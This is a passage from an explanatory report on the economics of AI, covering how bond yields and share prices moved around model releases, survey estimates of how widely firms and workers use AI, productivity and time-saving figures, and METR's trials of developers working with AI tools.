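The rate is "real" because it excludes inflation. The 2 is an assumption about how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer. If investors expected growth of 3% a year instead of 2%, the interest rate would rise by two percentage points. A one-point rise in the yearly chance of catastrophe would raise the rate by one point.

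### What happened around 30 releases

Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell looked for changes in US government bond yields around major AI model releases. They identified 30 distinct days between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI made such a release, and followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each date to 30 trading days after it. Sixteen of the dates were in 2025, so many of these periods overlapped. Where they did, Andrews and Farboodi divided each day's change in yields among the releases involved, assuming that the effects add up.

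Yields fell, whereas the basic theory predicts that good news about AI will raise them. They fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds moved similarly.

Many other things moved bond prices in those years, including inflation reports and Federal Reserve decisions. To see how often chance would produce such a pattern, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. They also corrected for having tested many kinds of bond. The random dates produced a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time when the window was three weeks either side of a date, and 13% of the time when it was six weeks.

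A second test allows for one laboratory's release prompting another's. Andrews and Farboodi kept the real release dates and shifted the full yield history backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This time the figures were 8% and 15%. The evidence that yields fall within three weeks of a release is therefore reasonably good, but it is weak over the longer period.

Yields fell more around the 17 releases that brought Metaculus's forecast date for AGI forward than around all 30 releases together. Random dates matched that result less than 1% of the time over the shorter period and 4% of the time over the longer one. There was no detectable change in yields around the other 13.

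No single release was responsible for the falls. This was a particular concern with GPT-4, which came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank had shaken the bond market. The falls also held at longer maturities when Andrews and Farboodi replaced the random dates with days of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or technology conferences.

The main complication is that yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Some investors may have learned what was coming from early testers, rumours or teasers. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But something else could also have moved yields, such as economic news that happened to arrive in the same weeks. The checks make this less likely but don't rule it out.

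### What lower yields could mean

Taken literally, the simplified theory implies that the average release lowered investors' expectations of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, it lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either catastrophe or such abundance that nobody needs to save, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. It is hard to believe that investors watched three years of rapid AI progress and concluded that the economy would grow almost 1.5 points a year more slowly. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

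They discuss several other explanations. AI might make the economy grow while shifting wealth towards shareholders. People who hold safe bonds might then expect to be poorer, perhaps because AI threatens their wages, and save more. AI might also make rich households richer, and because they save a large share of what they gain, more money would go into bonds. In both cases yields would fall even though growth was speeding up.

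A third explanation is that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen, but it showed no consistent pattern around the releases. Some economists expect AI to push interest rates up because companies will borrow more to invest in it, but the bond data so far don't support this.

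None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news about AI but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't very bad. Even around the 13 releases that pushed back the forecast date for AGI, the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. Nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was soon too close to 100% to rise much further.

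### Open-weight models and AI-exposed shares

All 30 releases came from companies that keep their main models private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by the Columbia University economist Björkegren (2026), also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its sample of 47 models released up to August 2025 includes 23 open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, and rose by about the same amount around open-weight releases. For the two groups combined, the effect was roughly zero.

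The contrast could reflect who benefits. If open-weight models spread the gains more widely, ordinary bondholders might expect to be richer, or more companies might borrow to build their own systems. But the rise around open-weight releases was harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the AGI date forward and those that moved it back, which is in tension with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Andrews and Farboodi report similar findings after adding Meta and DeepSeek to their list, so the conclusion depends partly on which models count as major releases.

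Andrews and Farboodi saw little change in the S&P 500 index or in Nvidia's share price around releases. But an index can stay still while some of its companies gain and others lose. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) looked for such differences using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. They measured weekly growth in AI use and estimated each company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with that growth. They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

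In the five days around a frontier release, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for well-known patterns in share returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which is only marginally significant. Releases of less advanced models had a smaller effect. From January 2024 to April 2026, the most exposed companies did better by 0.6% a week, or 0.34% excluding weeks with frontier releases. Investors therefore seem to learn about AI steadily, with larger revisions around launches.

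A lead of 0.6% a week would compound to about 37% a year, which can't continue for long. Borri and colleagues warn that their figures describe an early, fast-moving period. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and probably attracts more developers than ordinary customers.

### DeepSeek and the software shares

Two market shocks show how hard it is to interpret a single case. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many benchmarks, and DeepSeek had said that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million in computing. A week later, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

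Investors feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips. But the $6 million figure excluded earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the hardware. Cheaper AI can also lead people to use so much more of it that demand for chips rises. Later evidence fits that argument better than the investors' fear. Nvidia's shares reached a new high within six months, and Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December 2025. Government bond yields also fell on the day of the crash, as money moved from shares into safer assets, so the best-known open-weight release went against Björkegren's average.

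The software sell-off of February 2026 happened without a new model release. On 30 January Anthropic published add-ons for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one for reviewing contracts. On 3 February investors sold shares in companies whose products such an agent might replace, and the day's losses came to roughly $285 billion. Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database, fell by about 16%. The add-ons were mostly instructions and connections for a model already on sale, so investors were reassessing which businesses it threatened. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, came out two days after the sell-off. Investors may have been too hasty about Thomson Reuters, since an agent that reviews contracts still needs reliable legal sources.

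### How much one release should change beliefs

Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay on AI as a "normal" technology after GPT-5 disappointed people, which they found strange. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they asked how reliable people's evidence could be if an update to one product changed their view of where AI was heading. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt their essay either, because they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly.

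A simple calculation supports them. Suppose somebody thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. Companies can oversell or botch a launch in either case, so say 40% of launches disappoint if progress is fast and 60% if it is slow. One disappointing launch should then lower the probability of fast progress from 50% to 40%, and five in a row should lower it to about 12%. GPT-5 deserved even less weight, since Wiblin notes that its capabilities were on the existing trend.

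The same reasoning applies to the bond studies. Suppose yields move by about 0.05 percentage points on an ordinary day, in either direction. Over 60 days, those random moves would typically add up to about 0.4 points (0.05 × √60), several times the average effect of a release. Nobody could detect the effect of GPT-5 or Claude 4 alone in such data. Researchers needed 30 releases to find a pattern, and economists still disagree about what it means.

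Forecasters' record in 2025 is another reason for caution. The Metaculus date moved back by more than two years while benchmark progress was unusually fast, and the AI Futures Project reversed direction within a few months. The best-justified forecast changes relied on several measurements at once, as in April 2026, or on months of data from inside a company.

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is too strict when people have said in advance what a certain kind of model will not be able to do. In that case, a single release can rightly change minds. In 2025, some sceptics said that AI agents wouldn't do substantial work until models could keep learning on the job or had a fundamentally different design. Claude Opus 4.5 met neither condition, and within weeks of its release programmers were trusting it with whole projects.

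## How quickly are people and firms taking up the tools?

Programmers took up Claude Opus 4.5 quickly, but estimates of how fast everyone else has adopted AI vary by survey. In November 2025, about 17% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In the same month, 41% of workers in another survey said they used generative AI for their jobs, and a survey of executives implied that 78% of American workers were at firms that used AI.

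### Firms, workers and executives

All three figures can be right because the surveys count different things, as Allen explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. Every two weeks the Census Bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses, and around 20,000 reply. It asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". Each business counts once, whatever its size.

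A group of economists runs the Real-Time Population Survey online every quarter with about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. They define generative AI, give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then ask people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). The question sets no minimum, so someone who uses a chatbot for work once a month can answer yes. It probably misses AI that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions.

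The executives answered the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty. Its 78% figure weights each firm by its number of employees, which makes a big difference. In a town with 99 five-worker shops and one 600-worker hospital, if the hospital and 18 of the shops use AI, 19% of employers use it, but they employ 63% of the workers. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are under 1% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

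Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports results from more detailed AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment, which is still less than half the executives' figure. Allen suggests that people answering the Census survey may think the question means substantial use, or may not know what their colleagues do, while executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. Some use also happens without the firm's involvement. In the Census data, employees used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it as a business.

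The highest figures come from samples that favour companies that are large or keen on AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with two such samples. The consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries whether their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, and over a third of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. This method misses the use of free tools and counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

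| Source | What counts as adoption | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | The business used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% of firms (to 1 November 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | The worker uses generative AI for the job | 45% of workers (May 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | The person uses it at work or elsewhere | 62% of adults aged 18–64 (May 2026) |
| Ramp | The business paid for AI that month | 55.9% of Ramp's customers (September 2026) |
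| Survey of Business Uncertainty | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | 78% of workers, by employer (November 2025) |
| McKinsey | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% of respondents (May–June 2026) |

The Census survey is the best source for the share of American firms that use AI, because its sample closely matches the actual mix of firms. The Real-Time Population Survey is better for the share of people who use it. The executives' figure is closer to an upper limit on how many workers could have access to AI through their employer.

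### How the Census question changed

The Census figure also depends on when the bureau asked, because the wording of its question changed. From September 2023 until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A plumber who wrote advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. Nathan Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, points out that a firm that needs AI to make its product uses it differently from one that has only automated its customer service. Under the old wording, adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

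In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions" and measured adoption at 17.3% in the first survey that used it. Reported use rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, probably because factories are more likely to use AI in the office than on the production line. In a chart that joins the two series, most of the increase comes from the change in wording.

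The new series has risen quickly too. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. It was 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the bureau's results. Adoption therefore rose 2.2 percentage points in the first 24 weeks and 5.1 points in the next 22.

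The survey's wording changed again after President Trump signed an executive order in September 2026 renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that from 19 October the bureau asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. In the first two surveys with the new wording, 24.2% and 25.0% of businesses reported using it. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses are now unsure whether they use AI, compared with 10% to 11% in Allen's figures for late 2025, but nobody has shown that the new name is the reason. The change doesn't seem to have distorted the share of users much, since that share had sometimes moved by a point or more between surveys before the new wording.

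### Faster than the personal computer?

The best evidence that people have taken up generative AI quickly is a comparison with the personal computer and the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares adoption of the three technologies by the number of years since each one's first mass-market product. It counts from 1981 for the PC, when IBM released its first model, from 1995 for the internet, and from 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT was released. Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled their questions on those the government had asked about computers between 1984 and 2003, which makes the answers easier to compare.

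By late 2024, 45% of working-age Americans used generative AI, and 27% of workers had used it for work in the previous week. Overall adoption had been faster than for the PC or the internet, but adoption at work had been only about as fast as for the PC. The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from about 31% in November 2024 to 45% in May 2026.

The comparison depends on the starting dates. Companies were selling writing tools built on GPT-3 well before ChatGPT, and counting from then would make the adoption of generative AI look slower. Hobbyists were buying personal computers before 1981, so an earlier start for the PC would make generative AI look faster. No starting date is obviously correct, but ChatGPT's release is a sensible choice because few people outside the technology industry had used a language model before it.

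The comparison also assumes that a "yes" means the same thing for each technology. An early PC cost well over $1,000, and a firm that bought one had a strong reason to use it. ChatGPT was free and worked on computers and phones that people already owned, over an internet connection they already paid for. Generative AI spread quickly partly because the PC and the internet had spread first. Its adoption was still fast, but trying it was a much smaller commitment than buying a PC, so the share of people who use it at all is a weaker guide to how much it changes their work.

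### Widespread but shallow

Bick, Blandin and colleagues call the current use of generative AI "widespread but shallow". They asked workers for their occupation, showed them the ten most important tasks listed for it in O\*NET, and asked which of these they did and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. The results combine four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026.

In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but more than 70% did in only about one in six. The highest rate for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. In most office jobs, some workers now use AI for at least one task, while many of their colleagues don't use it at all. The type of task explained only about 11% of the variation in which workers used AI for which tasks. Also accounting for differences between individual workers raised this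 to 44%, so some people use it for many tasks while others doing the same work use it for none.

These data also provide a check on the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. The narrowest score, which covers what a chatbot could do alone in 2023, explained under 5% of the variation in use between occupations. The broadest, which gives full weight to tasks that need extra software, explained about half. It overestimated use in clerical work, where the researchers' model predicted that 54% of receptionists would use generative AI, but only 8% did. The model underestimated use among construction equipment operators, predicting 20% when the figure was 61%. Some of these occupations may have had only a few dozen respondents, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the overestimate appears across many clerical jobs.

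Use also appears light by other measures of intensity. In November 2025, only 12% of workers used generative AI every day, according to Allen. Among firms in the Census data that used AI, 57% applied it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing.

Spending is even more uneven. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the median firm spent $11.38 per employee per month on AI in mid-2026, the top 10% spent at least $611, and the top 1% spent about $7,450, roughly 650 times the median. Ramp's economists have shifted their focus to spending because they think the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%", although their index was still 56% in September. The shift still makes sense because two firms that both count as adopters may use very different amounts of AI.

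### From hours to productivity

Intensity determines how much adoption can add to the economy. The simplest calculation is:

productivity gain ≈ share of work hours assisted × share of that time saved

In the first version of their paper comparing the adoption of generative AI with that of the PC, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours. The range was wide because workers had reported their use in broad time bands. Experiments had typically found that AI saved about a quarter of the time on the tasks tested, which would imply a productivity gain of between 0.125% and 0.875%. A later version raised the estimate of hours assisted to between 1% and 7%, which doubles the implied gain to between 0.25% and 1.75%.

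The newest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, come from the same survey. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the share of work hours assisted by AI at 6.3%, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. If AI saves a quarter of that time, the saving is 38 minutes a week, or 1.6% of work hours. Respondents also estimated how many more hours they would have needed without AI. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the average saving on this measure was 2.2% across all workers, including those who never use AI.

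The workers' estimates roughly agree with the experiments. If people spend 6.3 of every 100 working hours using AI, and would have needed another 2.2 hours without it, the same work would have taken 8.5 hours. AI would then have saved about a quarter of the time, as it did in the experiments. This gives some support to the workers' estimates, though people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI.

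AI's contribution to economic growth depends on how fast this time saving increases. It rose from 1.4% in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% a year and a half later, or about half a percentage point a year. American productivity has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, so if workers turned every saved minute into extra output, AI would be adding the equivalent of about a quarter of normal growth. That is valuable but hard to distinguish from the usual ups and downs. In practice, workers spend some of the saved time on breaks, more careful work or checking the AI, and in Denmark the savings had almost no effect on earnings.

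Most of the increase in time saved comes from new users. Around 27% of workers used generative AI in a typical week in late 2024, and the total saving of 1.4% of all workers' hours equals about 5.2% of those users' hours. By the second quarter of 2026, 39% of workers used it each week and saved about 5.5% of their hours. FRED Blog concludes that existing users are using the tools more, but Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that the average time users spent with generative AI at work was flat from November 2024 to May 2026. The models improved a lot over that period, so it is surprising that the average user's time savings rose so little. This may be partly because newer users are less enthusiastic and pull down the average, hiding growing use among people who started earlier.

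### What executives have seen, and what they expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of the firms had adopted AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but on average for only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

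The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. They expected it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, while their employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. That productivity gain is much smaller than most launch-day promises imply. It comes to a little under half a percentage point a year, about the rate at which workers' reported time savings have been growing.

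Workers can be saving time even though executives don't report past gains. A 2% saving is less than an hour a week per employee, and a firm's sales and costs change by more than 2% for many other reasons. Workers may also keep some of the saved time for themselves. Results were more positive in McKinsey's survey, which covers larger firms. In that survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in earnings, though they had no way of knowing what earnings would have been without it.

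Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found in official statistics that industries that use more AI have recently had faster productivity growth, in Europe as well as in the United States. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth, and industries that took up AI first, such as software, might have had it anyway.

Firms have been much better at predicting their own adoption. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% expected to be using it within six months, and adoption had reached 21% to 22% by the following summer. An owner who has already chosen a product and a budget can forecast the next six months fairly well, but predicting the product's effect on profits over three years is much harder.

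### Whether releases speed up adoption

If better models persuaded people to start using AI, adoption should jump after major releases. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data to show that the share of businesses paying for AI rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT came out and has climbed steadily since.

Census figures show no clear jump in adoption after any release in the past year. Adoption was 20.6% in the survey that ended five days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the same as in the two surveys before it. It rose by 1.1 percentage points in the next survey, but it had risen by the same amount in mid-May. After OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, adoption was 23.8% in two surveys in a row.

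Small dips can mislead as well. In September 2025, a month after GPT-5's poor reception, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data in which AI use at the largest companies had slipped from about 14% to 12%. The dip was probably noise or a short pause rather than a sign that business was losing interest. Willison redrew the chart a year later with the new question, and use at companies with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30% in early 2026 to 41% in October.

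Releases have a much clearer effect on which supplier a firm pays. The table uses monthly data from Ramp, reported in its *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), and in VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026).

| Month | Pay for any AI | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic | Some releases since the previous row |
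|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 44.8% | 35.8% | 14.3% | |
| January 2026 | 46.8% | 35.9% | 19.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| April 2026 | 50.6% | 32.3% | 34.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex |

In six months the share of businesses paying Anthropic more than doubled, while the share paying for any AI rose by about six points. In April Anthropic gained 3.8 points and OpenAI lost 2.9, but the share paying for any AI barely changed. Many firms evidently added a second supplier or switched. The two companies' shares add up to more than the 50.6% of businesses that paid for any AI, so at least 16% of all businesses must have been paying both.

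The total grew somewhat faster after January, which fits the winter's enthusiasm for coding agents. In December, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) linked the year's earlier growth to a big improvement in the models and argued that the effect had faded. Growth resumed within weeks but was spread over several months. Firms often need time to approve a purchase, and monthly payment data can't show exactly when they decided.

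Some jumps in adoption came from new ways of using AI. Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 3.6 percentage points in March 2025, soon after it previewed Claude Code. Okta, which makes software for managing employees' logins, also dates a burst of new accounts to that spring, when Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor quickly became popular. ChatGPT fit the same pattern in 2022. A new way of using AI gives non-users more reason to start than a higher-scoring model in the same chat window does.

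Existing users may respond more to better models. In 2025 OpenAI reported that people who joined ChatGPT in its first months sent fewer messages during 2023 and 2024, then more than ever from late 2024, when reasoning models were arriving. Anthropic reported that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. On OpenRouter, programming grew from roughly a tenth of the text processed to more than half during 2025, though this is weak evidence about office workers.

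Company records like these show changes in use that surveys miss, but they contain no information about people who don't use AI. They are also hard to connect to jobs, because a lawyer editing a contract and a student editing an essay can look the same in the logs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task.

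The most capable models don't always attract the most use. Anthropic's monthly gain among Ramp's customers shrank from 2.5 points to 0.34 over the summer in which it released Fable 5. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, called adoption of the model "mediocre" in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell by almost 10% in August, partly because engineers were on holiday and prices were falling. Much of the growth in volume came from cheaper models, which some companies had made the default for their staff.

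## Why does use lag behind what the models can do?

Between late 2024 and mid-2026 the models improved enormously, but the average time their users saved at work hardly changed. The best-known explanation for gaps like this is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread the way other powerful technologies have, at a pace that depends mostly on people and organisations.

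### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects into four stages and argue that a different factor limits the speed of each. The examples in the table are from slides Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Large language models | Research and computing power |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making a model reliable and convenient enough for a particular job |
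| Early adoption by individuals | People creating simple apps with AI | Learning what the tool is good for, and changing habits |
| Adaptation by organisations and institutions | Extreme personalisation | Rewriting job descriptions, contracts, professional rules and laws |

Contract review illustrates the lag. After a laboratory trains a model that can spot a risky clause, a software company has to connect it to lawyers' document systems and make it show where each answer came from. A lawyer then has to use it for some weeks to learn which clauses it misses. Finally, a firm that bills by the hour has to decide what to charge for work that now takes ten minutes, and its insurer has to decide whether to cover the mistakes. A better model speeds up the first stage and helps somewhat with integration and testing, but does little to settle pricing and insurance.

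The third stage is harder than it sounds because it isn't obvious which tasks a model does well. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range. On a task outside that range, they did worse than colleagues without AI, and nothing in the chat window showed which kind of task they had.

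The fourth stage is the least predictable because it often requires people with different interests to agree. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also think that AI often speeds up work that wasn't the bottleneck, since earlier software had already made the easy gains. In law, faster drafting may only lead both sides to write more documents.

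### The "thinking" models

OpenAI's reasoning models, which it also calls "thinking" models, were for example on sale but hardly used at first. The first came out in September 2024, but ChatGPT users had to pick one from a menu or press a button, and most never did. In August 2025, GPT-5 began to choose for them, and Altman reported an immediate jump in use of the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that less than 1% of users had been using thinking models on any given day, almost a year after their release. That slightly overstates the case, because Altman's figure covered only free users, who did not get a reasoning model until early 2025. But free users greatly outnumber subscribers. Altman reported that 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model. If one user in twenty was a Plus subscriber, the share among all users was at most about 1.3% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 7%).

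Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a case of deployment without diffusion. Deployment means making a capability available, which software companies can now do in a day. Diffusion also depends on how long people use it and for what. They apply the same test to the claim that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, which rests mainly on counts of users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the number at 700 million or more a week. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it leaves out the next 100 million, which apparently took another year. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but that includes software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11%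 the year before.

But the thinking models also offer some support to people who expect faster change. In August 2025 OpenAI changed the product, and within days at least seven times as many free users were using a reasoning model, without having to learn anything. So a lag that looked like slow human learning was partly caused by a badly designed menu, which companies can fix as fast as they can publish software. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since product design is one of their four stages, and they count GPT-5 as a success for that reason. The two sides disagree about how much of the remaining lag better product design could remove.

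### Factories and the electric motor

The historical case for expecting slow adoption comes largely from the economist Paul David, who in 1990 tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Robert Solow had joked three years earlier that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that electricity had followed the same course. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then rose sharply.

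Factories were slow to gain from electric motors because their buildings were designed for steam. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power stood nearest the engine, and factories had several floors to keep the shafts short. The first owners to buy electric motors often used one big motor to turn the old shafts, which saved some fuel but brought little other benefit. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then build on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. That required a new building, and few owners would scrap a good factory to get one.

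Many firms now use chatbots in roughly the way those first owners used motors, fitting them into a process designed for people without them.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this kind of history with a model they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to spend heavily on training, new processes and reorganised data. Official statistics count the cost of this work but mostly omit what it produces, such as a reorganised department, because firms don't sell it. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later.

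Suppose an insurer's 100 employees each handle 100 claims a year, or 10,000 in total. In the first year, 20 of them stop handling claims to redesign the process around AI, so the firm handles only 8,000 claims and output per employee falls by 20%. In the second year, all 100 handle claims again, at 130 each. Output per employee is now 30% higher than at the start, but the statistics show a one-year jump of 62.5%, from 80 to 130. An observer at the end of the first year would have concluded that AI had made the firm less productive. "The Productivity J-Curve" estimated that, after counting computer-related investments of this kind, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures.

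Sarma and colleagues consider the Danish finding of almost no effect on earnings and hours consistent with a J-curve. So far, it is also consistent with a technology that never brings large gains, because the early part of a J-curve looks like the start of a decline. The theory needs evidence that firms are reorganising, but most American firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer functions. The J-curve also cannot explain the small time savings that workers report, because those figures come from surveys of workers, not from national accounts.

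### The developers who thought they were faster

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on skilled people comes from METR, the non-profit that also measures the time horizons of AI models. From February to June 2025, it followed 16 experienced developers as they did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

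The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

These were large, mature projects with high standards, and the developers already knew them well, so the AI could add little to what they knew and had many chances to make mistakes. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. The result is weak evidence about beginners or new projects and no evidence about the agents that appeared later, though people still quote it as if it described AI in general. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what METR measured matters more now, because most figures on time saved come from asking people.

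METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results the following February. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time returning developers took by 18% (range: 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change, but METR thinks both estimates probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI.

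Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. AI cuts four of them from 20 hours each to 2 and doesn't speed up the other six, which take 5 hours each. That reduces the total from 110 hours to 38, a saving of 65%. If the developer submits only the six, the experiment would show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

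METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and value. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week works much faster, but adds little value if the project hardly needs a dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know the 2025 trial best, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

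A newer study design gives every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Some used Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and others used Claude Fable 5, released in June. The second group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the first achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast, a large gain from four months of releases. But this task had a clear score, the program's speed, and few office jobs have one.

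### Why programmers moved first

Use has come closest to keeping up with capability in software development. By February 2026, Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the changes that people saved to GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's pay to keep AI tools for that month, although METR considers this weak evidence. METR also had difficulty finding people who would work without AI, which shows that they value the tools and doesn't depend on anyone's estimate.

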